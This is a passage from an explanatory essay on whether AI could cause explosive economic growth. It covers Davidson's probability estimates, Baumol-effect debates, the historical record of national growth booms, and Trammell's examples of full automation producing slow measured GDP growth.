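Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, thought explosive growth might "eat itself" in this way, according to *On not feeling the AGI*. People want both shoes and live concerts, and an endless supply of cheap shoes doesn't replace the concerts. New products could postpone the problem by giving people something else to buy, although Trammell gives an example in which new goods slow measured growth.

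Davidson accepts that a few tasks that resist automation could prevent explosive growth, but doubts that the bottleneck would last. An economy with vast machine intelligence could use it to automate the remaining tasks, or reorganise work to avoid them. Some people will always want a human priest or carer, but a group without that preference could grow explosively by itself. He also doubts that governments would let spending on automated weapons and the control of resources shrink towards zero, as the Baumol effect implies. Even a permanent bottleneck would allow a boom before it limited growth.

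The size of the boom depends heavily on ρ. If AI made half of the economy's inputs practically unlimited, output under the formula would rise to 0.5^(1/ρ) times its old level. That is a gain of 19 per cent with ρ at −4, 100 per cent at −1 and 190 per cent at −0.65. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports the 19 per cent figure, from an illustrative calculation by the growth economist Chad Jones of what replacing all cognitive labour would do to GDP.

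The last value is the default in GATE, a model of AI and the economy described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. In GATE, growth can pass 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, but growth above 30 per cent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 per cent of them. So economists who agree on the Baumol effect can still disagree widely about its size, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of cognitive work is automated.

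Jones and Christopher Tonetti have estimated how such "weak links" shaped past growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* praises their work but doubts that it will change optimists' minds, because nothing in the model is specific to AI. Optimists expect AI to take over the weak links, which earlier machines couldn't do, so the record of those machines has little bearing on their prediction.

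### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson's full calculation starts with a 45 per cent chance that by 2080 developers build a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top remote worker can. He gives an 80 per cent chance that AI of this kind would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 per cent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would stop it:

0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27.

He adds a small chance of explosive growth without such AI and rounds the total to 30 per cent. He writes that on another day he might have said 15 or 60. In his main text he claims only that the probability is above 10 per cent. Davidson's figure conditional on sufficiently advanced AI is about 60 per cent, but Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30 per cent as the conditional figure.

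The 45 per cent now looks too low. Davidson based it mostly on Cotra's method in 2021, and Cotra now expects such AI many years earlier than she did then. If the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 were 90 per cent, the same calculation would give 54 per cent. The 60 per cent is now the more important figure, and it depends on economics rather than on when the AI arrives.

Davidson thought a slowdown was more likely than explosive growth. He gave a 40 per cent probability to growth in output per person slowing to below 1.5 per cent a year, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. He gave 25 per cent to growth staying in its usual range, and only 8 per cent to a lasting rise to between 5 and 30 per cent.

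Economists were far more sceptical. In the survey Davidson used, every expert was at least 90 per cent sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. But the survey organisers showed them only twentieth-century data and didn't ask about unlikely outcomes, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 per cent above its highest previous level, which excludes recoveries from a disaster. They call the increasing-returns argument for explosive growth relatively strong. They take regulation seriously as an argument against it, though they think stopping AI would require lasting cooperation between countries that all have reasons to defect. They also see real uncertainty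 about scarce inputs and the speed of automation. They find arguments from physical limits or a preference for human-made goods least convincing, because critics seldom calculate how much growth these would still allow.

Their second argument for explosive growth needs no new ideas at all. If technology stands still but firms can build AI workers, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when each worker costs less than

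$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At 2023 hardware prices, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs about $15,000, and at that price a savings rate of 20 per cent is enough. At $50,000, people would have to save 46 per cent. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, stresses how uncertain the cost of running such systems is.

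The most recent sceptics are Moll and his fellow economist Alex Imas. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in September 2026, Moll and Imas agree that AI's capabilities are exploding and that standard theory permits explosive growth. They show that a textbook model can produce it. But they argue that such models rely on five assumptions that must all hold, and consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Each assumption corresponds to something in the equations above:

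| Assumption | Where it enters the models | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | How soon Y = A × K applies | In GATE, automating 30% of tasks is enough for 20% growth |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines make | The Baumol effect, through ρ and b | AI may automate the remaining tasks or create new products |
| People buy the output and firms invest to make it | The invested share, s | Erdil and Besiroglu need a savings rate of only 20% if AI workers are cheap |
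| No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value | Losses of capital, δ | Losses would have to be large and repeated to cancel fast growth |
| AI automates research and technology explodes | Research effort, I | Machines that build machines can bring fast growth without new ideas |

Moll and Imas's argument is strong on the assumptions about spending and economy-wide automation, since growth could be capped if either fails. Given Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, double-digit growth doesn't seem to require the assumption about research, although AI workers might never get cheap enough without it.

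They also recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, close to the 4 to 5 per cent that they consider a reasonable baseline, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent. This is a good way to see what a forecast implies, but it isn't evidence against the forecast, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from living with slow growth. Even slow growth eventually produces strange results. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that growing 3.5 per cent a year for a century makes an economy 30 times larger, which couldn't run on the resources people use today.

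Moll has bet that growth in the United States will not reach 15 per cent by 2033. He and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their argument is consistent with Davidson's odds.

Other critics doubt the models themselves. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, the sceptical side argues that a model's simplifications become riskier the further one takes it from the conditions it was built to explain. Besiroglu replies that growth sped up after both the farming and the industrial revolutions, so another acceleration would have precedents. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* raises the concern that people concerned with AI rely too much on one family of theories, in which more researchers mean faster progress. In a rival family, a larger workforce also creates more product lines, which spreads the researchers more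 thinly. Davidson put about 75 per cent on the first family as an explanation of recent growth, so he had made only a small allowance for this doubt.

### When machines do the research

AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, and theorists in 2026 have studied whether this could set off explosive growth before machines can do all other work. The usual test depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling the efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same computers. If r is 1.2, a doubling of the researchers leads to further increases of 2.3 times, 2.7 times and 3.3 times, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the increases shrink to 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4 times, and progress fades.

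Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers estimate r from history by checking whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the effort that went into them. But a million AI researchers working for a day may achieve less than a thousand working for three years, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A historical estimate of r could therefore make an explosion look closer than it is.

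*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second test. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers can run, and capability determines which research tasks they can do. Returns have to be above one for both. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some essential part of the research, people have to do that part and progress slows to their pace. If it can do new tasks but becomes no more efficient, there are too few AI researchers to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

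Faster research also has to reach the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that automating production can sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating research may not. If people still do all the production, better technology raises each worker's output, but the economy can't turn that extra output into more workers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. In its model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined effect of these feedbacks outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single field's feedback would be strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and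 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. As with Roodman's date, the infinite output marks where the model breaks down, but the simulation also shows that, in theory, growth can become explosive before AI has taken over most jobs.

### Does anything happen at 30 per cent?

The 30 per cent figure has no special status in any of these models. Growth depends on assumptions about how much people invest, how productive machines are and how quickly they wear out. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years brings growth of about 18 per cent a year. A model Hanson published in 2001 gives rates on the order of 40 per cent. Rearranging Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, with a savings rate of 20 per cent, gives growth of 30 per cent if AI workers cost $15,000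 each, about 18 per cent if they cost $30,000 and almost 50 per cent if they cost $7,500.

The key threshold in the models is the point at which output can be used to increase every input to production, including labour. Past that point, growth may accelerate or settle at a high rate, and where it accelerates, it passes 30 per cent and keeps rising. This is why Davidson gave so little probability to growth settling between 5 and 30 per cent.

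One year's growth rate can't show whether an economy has passed that point. In the example where machines do all the work and the research, growth of the machine stock starts at 10 per cent a year and takes 25 years to reach 30. In the sandwich economy, where people keep a tenth of the work, output grows more than 20 per cent a year for five years and then slows almost to a halt. In the third year, output is growing about 24 per cent a year in the sandwich economy and only 13 or 14 per cent in the fully automated one, although only the latter has escaped the limit that labour sets. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to know whether growth was rising or falling as the economy got bigger, and how much of people's spending still went on work that machines couldn't do.

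## The fastest national growth on record

Many countries have grown by more than 15, 20 or even 30 per cent in a single year. Nearly all of them were small economies with a new export, usually oil, or economies recovering from a collapse. Larger economies have grown by around 10 per cent a year for long periods while catching up with richer countries. The United States grew faster than that for a few years during the Second World War.

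| Episode | Measure | Fastest year | Average and length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–73 | Total | 13.1% (1960) | 9.2% for 18 years | Catch-up |
| South Korea, 1962–91 | Total | 15.0% (1973) | 9.5% for 29 years | Catch-up |
| Taiwan, 1962–78 | Total | 14.3% (1976) | 10.9% for 16 years | Catch-up |
| Singapore, 1965–73 | Total | 13.7% (1970) | 12.5% for 8 years | Catch-up |
| China, 1978–2011 | Per person | 13.7% (1984) | 8.8% for 33 years | Catch-up |
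| Libya, 1961–65 | Per person | 40% (1964) | 30% for 4 years | Oil |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1991–2001 | Per person | 140% (1997) | 33% for 10 years | Oil |
| Guyana, 2022–24 | Total | 62% (2022) | 47% for 3 years | Oil |
| United States, 1940–43 | Total | 18.9% (1942) | 17.9% for 3 years | War production |
| Lebanon, 1991 | Per person | 46% | 1 year | End of a civil war |
| Libya, 2012 | Per person | 92% | 1 year | End of a civil war |
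| Macao, 2023 | Per person | 75% | 1 year | Reopening after the pandemic |

Most of these rates come from series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan* and its counterparts for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore use the Penn World Table, an academic data set. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China* and the matching series for Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Macao and Lebanon use World Bank figures. The table omits Ireland's growth of about 25 per cent in 2015, which came mostly from multinational companies moving assets on paper.

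### Catching up with richer countries

A poor country can grow fast because other countries have already invented most of what it needs. In 1955, Japan could license or copy foreign methods of making steel and cars, which is much quicker than developing them. Its workers also had little equipment, so each new machine added a lot to output.

Of the two, the extra equipment seems to have mattered more. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for Singapore* shows productivity rising about 2.7 per cent a year between 1964 and 1970, while output grew almost 12 per cent. In Japan, productivity rose 2.3 per cent a year from 1954 to 1961 and output about 9 per cent. In both countries, roughly three-quarters of growth came from adding workers and capital. Neither would have met Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's productivity threshold, if that means three times the normal US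 rate of about 1 per cent.

Growth of this kind slows as the gap closes. Japan averaged 9.2 per cent a year until 1973, 4 per cent from then until 1991, and 0.7 per cent from 1991 to 2023. The *Growth Report*, a study of long booms by a commission of policymakers and economists, found only 13 economies that had averaged even 7 per cent a year for 25 years or longer since 1950.

AI could produce something similar in countries with few skilled workers. A country short of doctors or engineers might use AI to do part of their work, without spending decades training people. Firms that are slow to use AI could also copy those that use it well. But the richest economies have nobody ahead of them to copy, so AI could speed up their growth only by producing new technology or replacing workers.

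Catch-up growth also gives reason for caution about how quickly AI could raise output. Japan took 18 years to multiply its output fivefold, even though much of the technology already existed. Software spreads quickly, but the power stations, chip factories and robots that AI would need, like steelworks, spread more slowly.

### One new export

Equatorial Guinea was a very poor country until companies began pumping large amounts of oil off its coast in the 1990s. Output per person rose almost seventeenfold between 1991 and 2001. By 2024 it had fallen 61 per cent from its 2008 peak.

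Equatorial Guinea plainly had an enormous boom, but the exact growth rates are doubtful. Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* puts growth in total output in 1997 at 150 per cent, while Trading Economics gives 95 per cent, using data from the regional central bank.

Guyana, with about a million people, started producing oil at the end of 2019. Its economy had tripled by late 2023, according to IMF (2023). The IMF's *Guyana* (2025) puts average growth at 47 per cent a year for 2022 to 2024, the highest in the world. The fund later put growth at 19.3 per cent for 2025 and forecast 16.2 per cent for 2026, according to *Guyana set to remain Caribbean's fastest-growing economy*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information. The rate varies so much because production jumps each time a new floating oil vessel starts work. The World Bank expects two more vessels to start in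 2027.

Savings and the supply of workers limit growth in other economies, but much less in a small country with oil. Foreign companies pay for much of the equipment, and an offshore field needs few workers. A vessel that produces billions of dollars of oil a year can therefore multiply the country's output while most people's jobs hardly change. Other exports can do this too. Macao's output per person grew 24 per cent in 2004 and 25 per cent in 2010, as its casinos filled with visitors from mainland China.

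A small country that hosted a large share of the world's data centres could have a boom like Guyana's. Foreign firms would pay for the buildings and chips, the data centres would employ few local people, and measured output would rise sharply. The world as a whole can't grow this way, because it has no foreign investors to supply its capital and no foreign customers to buy its exports.

### Putting idle capacity back to work

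Libya's output per person halved in 2011, during its civil war, and rose 92 per cent in 2012. The oil wells and pipelines were mostly still there, so companies only had to restart them. Output per person was still 2 per cent lower than in 2010. Macao's rebound in 2023 was similar. Its hotels and casinos had been nearly empty during the pandemic, and even after they filled up again, output per person was 40 per cent below its 2013 peak.

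Post-war West Germany is the best-known case of rapid growth through rebuilding in a large economy. Bombing had destroyed less of its industrial equipment than the ruined cities suggested, but factories lacked coal, transport and a currency that people trusted. Once these returned, output grew at double-digit rates for several years. Japan also began its long boom by rebuilding, so the table starts in 1955, by which time catch-up had become the main source of growth.

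AI can't cause this kind of rebound growth unless an economy has first collapsed. A rebound restores output that people already knew how to produce, whereas transformative AI would have to raise output beyond its previous level. A forecaster could still confuse the two if an AI-related crash, a war or a large cyberattack came just before a boom.

Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes most rebounds if the records go back far enough. Lebanon's World Bank series starts in 1988, thirteen years into its civil war. In that series, output per person reached a new high in 1991 and rose another 14 per cent in 1992, just short of a 15 per cent threshold. Much of that growth was probably recovery from losses before 1988.

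The US war economy is harder to classify. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* shows growth of 17.7 per cent in 1941, 18.9 per cent in 1942 and 17.0 per cent in 1943. Output in 1940 was already at a record high, so this wasn't a rebound by the previous-peak test. But the workforce had grown since the 1920s, and millions of people were still unemployed after the Depression. The government put them, and many people who had never had paid jobs, to work building ships, aircraft and weapons.

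The population was growing only a little over 1 per cent a year, so output per person also rose by roughly 15 per cent or more in each of the three years. This would probably have counted as explosive growth under a wager like the 2026 bet, with its 15 per cent threshold and previous-peak rule. The figures are less reliable than usual because the government controlled many prices and bombers were not sold on an open market. Still, they show that a large, rich economy can grow by more than 15 per cent a year for a short time without any technology as radical as AI.

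### How the record compares with 15, 20 and 30 per cent

The choice of period changes which economy holds the record:

| | Best five years | Best ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.0% (1939–44) | 10.3% (1933–43) |
| Singapore | 13.3% (1967–72) | 11.3% (1964–74) |
| Taiwan | 12.2% (1968–73) | 11.6% (1963–73) |
| South Korea | 11.6% (1972–77) | 11.0% (1968–78) |
| China (per person) | 11.2% (1991–96) | 10.1% (2001–11) |
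| Japan | 11.1% (1965–70) | 10.4% (1959–69) |

Taiwan had the fastest ten-year growth in this group, averaging 11.6 per cent a year, which tripled its output. Over the same period, output would have grown fourfold at 15 per cent a year, sixfold at 20 per cent and almost fourteenfold at 30 per cent. Sustaining 15 per cent for a decade would therefore beat Taiwan's record by a few percentage points, while 30 per cent would be more than two and a half times that record.

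The US figures are a good reason to require sustained growth. The United States averaged 15.3 per cent a year over the four years to 1944, and 14.0 per cent over the five, so a 15 per cent threshold excludes the wartime boom only if growth must be sustained for at least five years. Output then fell 12 per cent in two years as the government stopped buying weapons, and in 1950 it was still below its 1944 level. A 20 per cent threshold would have excluded the boom even if it required only one year of growth.

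"Sustained" also has to mean more than a high average. Equatorial Guinea's output per person grew by an average of 30.6 per cent a year over the eleven years from 1991. That would have met Davidson's stricter definition, 30 per cent for more than ten years, if the definition applied to countries and allowed averages. Yet growth was 21 per cent or less in six of the first ten years, and output more than doubled in 1997 alone. Guyana's economy was more than six times its 2019 size by 2025, so it could stop growing today and still average more than 15 per cent a year for the decade to 2029. Requiring fast growth in every year, or nearly every year, would exclude booms that consist of a few huge jumps.

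Applying the threshold to world growth is a much simpler way to exclude the oil booms. Equatorial Guinea produces about $13 billion of the world's $118 trillion in annual output, so if its output doubled in a year, world growth would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A world threshold would also have excluded the American war boom, since growth of 19 per cent in a country with a quarter of world output adds less than five percentage points to world growth.

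Each condition removes something the others miss:

| Condition | What it excludes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from the previous peak | Libya in 2012, Macao in 2023 | Guyana, the US war boom |
| At least 15% in every year for five years | Rebounds, the US war boom, Equatorial Guinea's boom | A steadier boom in a small oil exporter |
| World output | Every national episode above | A rebound from a worldwide collapse |

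### Does the record rule out faster growth with AI?

No large economy has sustained growth of 15 per cent, let alone 30, and electricity and computers didn't noticeably speed up growth in the leading countries. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, for most technologies, this record is a convincing reason not to expect explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can cheaply do most or all of the work people do, because such AI has a substantial chance of causing explosive growth in nearly every model in the branch of growth theory they examine.

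Their exception depends on why past growth stopped where it did. The growth formula used earlier for the productivity threshold gives a rough answer:

g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1 − α) g_L.

Suppose that in an economy like Singapore's around 1970, productivity grows 3 per cent a year, the workforce grows 4 per cent, and capital's share of income is 0.4. Productivity and labour then contribute 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4 percentage points of growth, and any further growth has to come from capital. If the existing capital is worth two years' output and none of it wears out, increasing it by 10 per cent in a year requires investing 20 per cent of output.

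Now suppose instead that machines do all the work. Capital's share is 1, the number of workers no longer matters, and growth is simply 3 per cent plus the growth of capital. The investment needed at the start is:

| Output growth | Share of output invested, with human workers | Share of output invested, with machines doing all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 33% | 18% |
| 15% | 48% | 24% |
| 20% | 73% | 34% |
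| 30% | 123% | 54% |

An economy that depends on human workers and invests a third of its output grows 12 per cent a year, close to what the fastest Asian economies achieved. To grow 30 per cent, it would have to invest more than it produces. Oil exporters avoided this limit because foreigners paid for the equipment. The historical ceiling is therefore about what one would expect for economies that needed people to run their machines, and it is of little use for predicting how fast an economy without that need could grow.

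If machines did all the work, investing the same third of output would bring growth of almost 20 per cent. China has invested more than 40 per cent of its output for much of this century, which would be enough for about 23 per cent growth in this example. Growth of 30 per cent would still require investing more than half of output, unless the machines paid for themselves faster than capital does now. The countries that grew fastest in the past were short of both workers and capital, and AI would immediately remove only the shortage of workers.

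The record is therefore better evidence against growth of 30 per cent than against growth of 15 or 20 per cent. It is also much better evidence about AI that does only part of the work than about AI that does all of it. If people still have to do a large share of the work, firms will run short of workers much as firms in Japan and Singapore did, and 10 to 14 per cent is a reasonable guide to the fastest growth a large economy could sustain.

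## Trammell's example of full automation with slow measured growth

Most growth models predict that once machines can do all the work, growth will be faster than any large economy has ever sustained. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford University, takes those models seriously but doubts that full automation would necessarily speed up measured growth in real output. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) describes an economy in which machines do everything, people are far better off, and measured growth is 1.5 per cent a year.

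### The example step by step

The economy has a fixed population and two goods, an old one and a new one, and people consume whatever they make straight away. Everyone has the same tastes, which one can write as

U = ln x₁ + x₂,

where x₁ is each person's quantity of the old good and x₂ of the new. An extra unit of the old good is worth 1/x₁, so its value halves whenever the quantity doubles. An extra unit of the new good is always worth 1, because people never tire of it.

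Chain-weighted growth is the average growth of the two quantities, weighted by their shares of spending. At first only the old good exists, and its output grows 2 per cent a year. In year 0, when each person has one unit of it, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible.

For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30 per cent a year, compounded continuously, or 35 per cent from one year to the next. The two goods take the same effort to make, so they cost the same. A second unit of the old good would be worth less than a unit of the new one, so people keep consuming one unit of the old good and put all the extra capacity into the new one. By year 14 capacity has grown by a factor of e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67. Each person gets 1 unit of the old good and 66 of the new.

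After that, productivity in the old good grows 100 per cent a year, while productivity in the new good stops growing. Each time the quantity of the old good doubles, its price halves relative to the new good, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. People have no reason to buy more or less of the new good. Measured growth is therefore

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% = 1.5%.

| | Old good | New good | Old good's share of spending | Measured growth |
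|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Grows 2% a year | Does not exist | 100% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | Stays at 1 unit | Rises from 0 to 66 units | Falls from 100% to 1.5% | 30% |
| After year 14 | Grows 100% a year | Stays at 66 units | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Without the new good, growth would have been 30 per cent until year 14 and 100 per cent from then on. By year 24, measured output would be about 19,000 times higher than in the economy with both goods. Yet people with both goods must be better off, because they could consume what people in the other economy do by spending their whole income on the old good, and they choose not to.

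The arithmetic is right, but this economy would still cross a growth threshold. Its output per person grows 35 per cent a year for 14 years before growth slows, which meets even Davidson's stricter definition of 30 per cent for more than ten years. Trammell needs a more general argument to show that full automation can happen without any boom.

### Why the order of events changes measured growth

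Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, supplies one. With any number of goods, real consumption grows at the rate

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the growth of good i and σᵢ its share of spending. This average tracks welfare if everyone has the same, unchanging tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every level of income. Economists call tastes of the second kind homothetic.

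Under those conditions, one can write welfare as a function U that doubles whenever all the quantities double. Prices are proportional to what an extra unit of each good adds to U, so good i's share of spending is

σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ ÷ (U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ),

where Uᵢ is the gain from an extra unit. For a function with this doubling property, the sum in the brackets equals U. The formula for g then becomes the growth rate of U itself. Since U depends only on what people consume now, it doesn't matter how they got there.

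Real tastes aren't homothetic. A starving person spends most of their money on food, while a billionaire spends almost none. A good's share of spending can then depend on which other goods have already become plentiful, so the same increase in a good's output can add more to measured growth at one time than at another.

The tastes in the two-good example show how large the effect can be. Suppose people start with one unit of each good and end with ten of the old and nine of the new:

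| | First change | Second change | Output at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old good grows first | Old good × 10, at 50% of spending: output × 3.2 | New good × 9: output × 5 | 15.8 |
| New good grows first | New good × 9: output × 5 | Old good × 10, at 10% of spending: output × 1.3 | 6.3 |

Both paths start and finish with the same goods, and the calculation assumes perfect measurement at every moment. If each path took ten years, growth would average 32 per cent a year on the first and 20 per cent on the second, so only the first would pass a 30 per cent threshold.

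In an interview with Epoch AI in October 2025, Trammell imagined an alternative history of the United States that matches the real one atom for atom in 1950 and in 2025. In between, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and somebody invents the microwave in 2006. Unless tastes meet all the conditions above, he said, real growth over the 75 years could take any value, depending on what happened in between. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, thought this was a point about terminology, since in physics the work done on an object also depends on the path it took. Ho's point is fair, but comparing two possible futures by output requires a number that depends only on where each future ends up.

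Trammell's other main example is an economy with food and string quartets. Food production grows 5 per cent a year. At some point people invent the string quartet, and performances grow 1 per cent a year. People can enjoy only so much of either in a day. As food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and measured growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent. Over a century, 5 per cent growth multiplies output by 132, while 1 per cent growth multiplies it by 2.7. Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads* that measured output can end up higher by any factor in a world without quartets, even though people there have the same food and no music.

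If the quartets then disappeared, measured output would fall further. People would have exactly as much food as if nobody had ever played a quartet, but their measured output would be lower. Unlike the two-good example, this one has no boom before the slowdown.

Economists who study price indices have understood path dependence since at least the 1970s. Baqaee and Burstein, who are not writing about AI, also find that real consumption and real GDP are unreliable measures of welfare or production.

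### Why output works for comparing countries but not futures

Output works well as a measure in practice despite these theoretical problems. In his Nobel lecture, *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) calls output per person a very rough measure of prosperity, but notes that the huge gaps in output per person between countries go with sizable differences in poverty and life expectancy.

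Trammell explains this with an example in which goods are invented one after another. Food production grows 5 per cent a year, string quartets half as fast, haircuts a third as fast, and the nth good at 5/n per cent. The slowest-growing good eventually takes nearly all spending, so a society that invents nothing after food grows 5 per cent a year, while one that reaches the tenth good grows 0.5 per cent. Each new good makes people better off but lowers growth, so the more prosperous of these possible societies have lower output.

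Within any one future, though, output remains a good guide to prosperity. Countries with higher output can buy more of the goods available that year. A recession or a bad harvest lowers output and living standards together. Over a century both rise, because people get more of the old goods and some new ones. But all the evidence that output goes with prosperity comes from one history of technology, so forecasters can't infer from it how the two are related across possible futures.

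The ladder assumes that later inventions grow more slowly than earlier ones, but nothing requires this. Semiconductors, for example, have grown much faster than musical performances. Trammell offers two reasons why a greater variety of goods might still slow growth. Researchers have to spread themselves over more products, and firms that learn by producing learn slowly while they make only a few units of something. He thinks the link between growth and prosperity is weak across the futures that people should now consider likely, at least over 20 years or more. This is his judgement, since he doesn't assign probabilities to those futures.

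### How it differs from mismeasurement

Most complaints about GDP concern things it leaves out, such as home cooking, cleaner air and much of the benefit of free software. It also omits what buyers gain when a product costs far less than they would have paid. One commenter on a related essay imagined a cheap pill that adds 30 healthy years to everyone's life, which could lower measured output by putting much of the health-care industry out of business.

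These problems are hard, but economists already run surveys that put a value on free services. Trammell thinks better data could in principle fix every such omission if everyone had the same homothetic tastes. But even with perfect data, measured growth would be slow in his own examples. In the two-good economy, the new good first appears at exactly the price where people are about to start buying it, so statisticians miss no gain, and growth still falls to 1.5 per cent.

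### Is it just the Baumol effect?

Trammell's two-good example is close to the Baumol effect, the name Trammell and Jones use for the string quartet case. Davidson's reply to the Baumol effect is that AI could automate the remaining human tasks, but this doesn't apply to the two-good example because machines already do everything in it.

In a reply to Trammell, the commenter Jess Riedel argued that the slowdown comes from tastes rather than from automation or invention. Growth would also slow if the new good had always been available and productivity in making it had always grown more slowly than in making the old good. People would ignore the new good until they had enough of the old one, then shift their spending to it, and growth would gradually fall from the fast rate to the slow one. Riedel saw no particular reason for AI to expose such a quirk in tastes when earlier productivity gains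 had not, and so thought the past was a reasonable guide.

Trammell agreed that the mathematics is the same if the new good always existed. But he expects the technology that automates everything to also create products that people would otherwise never have made, so it wouldn't be a coincidence if the two changes arrived together. He also pointed out that an economy growing 30 per cent a year soon becomes hundreds of times larger, and people's tastes could easily change during that growth. Riedel doubted that there are many products people couldn't eventually have made without full automation.

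Riedel also thought the result needed an extreme contrast, such as one good that people tire of and another that they never do. Trammell has a version without that contrast, which he compares to books. People get the same limited enjoyment from every good, and each good becomes free and unlimited at its own date. Similarly, anyone can now open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. Production of each good explodes in turn, but by then nobody spends money on it, so total growth stays constant for ever. In his example, growth is 400 per cent per period, and a period can be any length. If it lasts a century, growth is about 4 per cent a year.

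This answers the complaint about unusual tastes, but the examples depend just as much on output of the new goods growing slowly. If productivity in the new good kept growing 10 per cent a year after year 14, instead of stopping, measured growth in the two-good economy would be about 11 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent. In a fully automated economy, machines could build more of the machines that make the new good, so growth would stay slow only if something limited this process. Trammell suggests that very advanced products may need many steps that must happen in sequence. That is possible, but nobody knows whether people would want such products enough to spend most of their income on them.

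### Wentworth's argument about smooth growth curves

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related argument four years earlier in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). US real output has grown about sixfold since 1960. This seemed far too little to Wentworth, because a laptop or a smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made one.

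Wentworth's explanation was the choice of prices. In his example, the price of brass falls by 90 per cent and its production rises fivefold, while the price and production of apples stay the same. Output grows 200 per cent at the old prices and 36 per cent at the new ones. If statisticians value past output at recent prices, goods that have become cheap hardly count, and real output mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Wentworth argued that the growth curve would therefore look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, so its smoothness through every earlier revolution is no evidence for or against the gradual arrival of AI that some people infer from it.

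The argument is weaker against chain-weighted figures such as BEA's, which would show growth of 102 per cent in the brass example. Wentworth knew about chain-weighting and thought his conclusion still held. He was partly right, because chained growth reflects a boom in a product only while people still spend a good deal on it.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay defended the official method with the example of wine bottled in 2058, which will go from impossible to buy to cheap in that year without anyone calling it a revolution. A fall in price matters only as much as buyers care about it, and spending shares are one way to measure that. Over a short period, real growth roughly measures how much people gained, even though the figures don't add up to a sensible total over many decades. By this standard, 1.5 per cent is the right growth rate for the two-good economy after year 14, because people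 are getting twice as much, every year or so, of something they hardly want more of. The figure misleads only people who mistake it for growth in what the economy could make, or who prefer the future without the new good because its growth is faster.

In an update to his essay, Wentworth proposed valuing output at the prices of an early year, such as 1960, as a guide to how strange the future will look to people today. Trammell disagrees, because if somebody found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that runs on it, output at this year's prices might grow enormously without the world looking very different. Riedel made the same point with transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. At that price, the transistors factories now make in a year would be worth far more than everything else in the world economy.

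Trammell doesn't think any single number can replace real output. To measure living standards, Trammell and Jones use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one whole death avoided. People pay more when the life ahead of them is better, or when money matters less to them. Correcting for the second effect gives

growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i,

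where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and i is the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one version of the calculation gives 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 per cent a year, or about a sevenfold rise. The usual method, which works from consumption, gives roughly a doubling. But if the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, welfare would have fallen by more than half since 1940. An estimate that sensitive couldn't settle whether a milestone had been reached.

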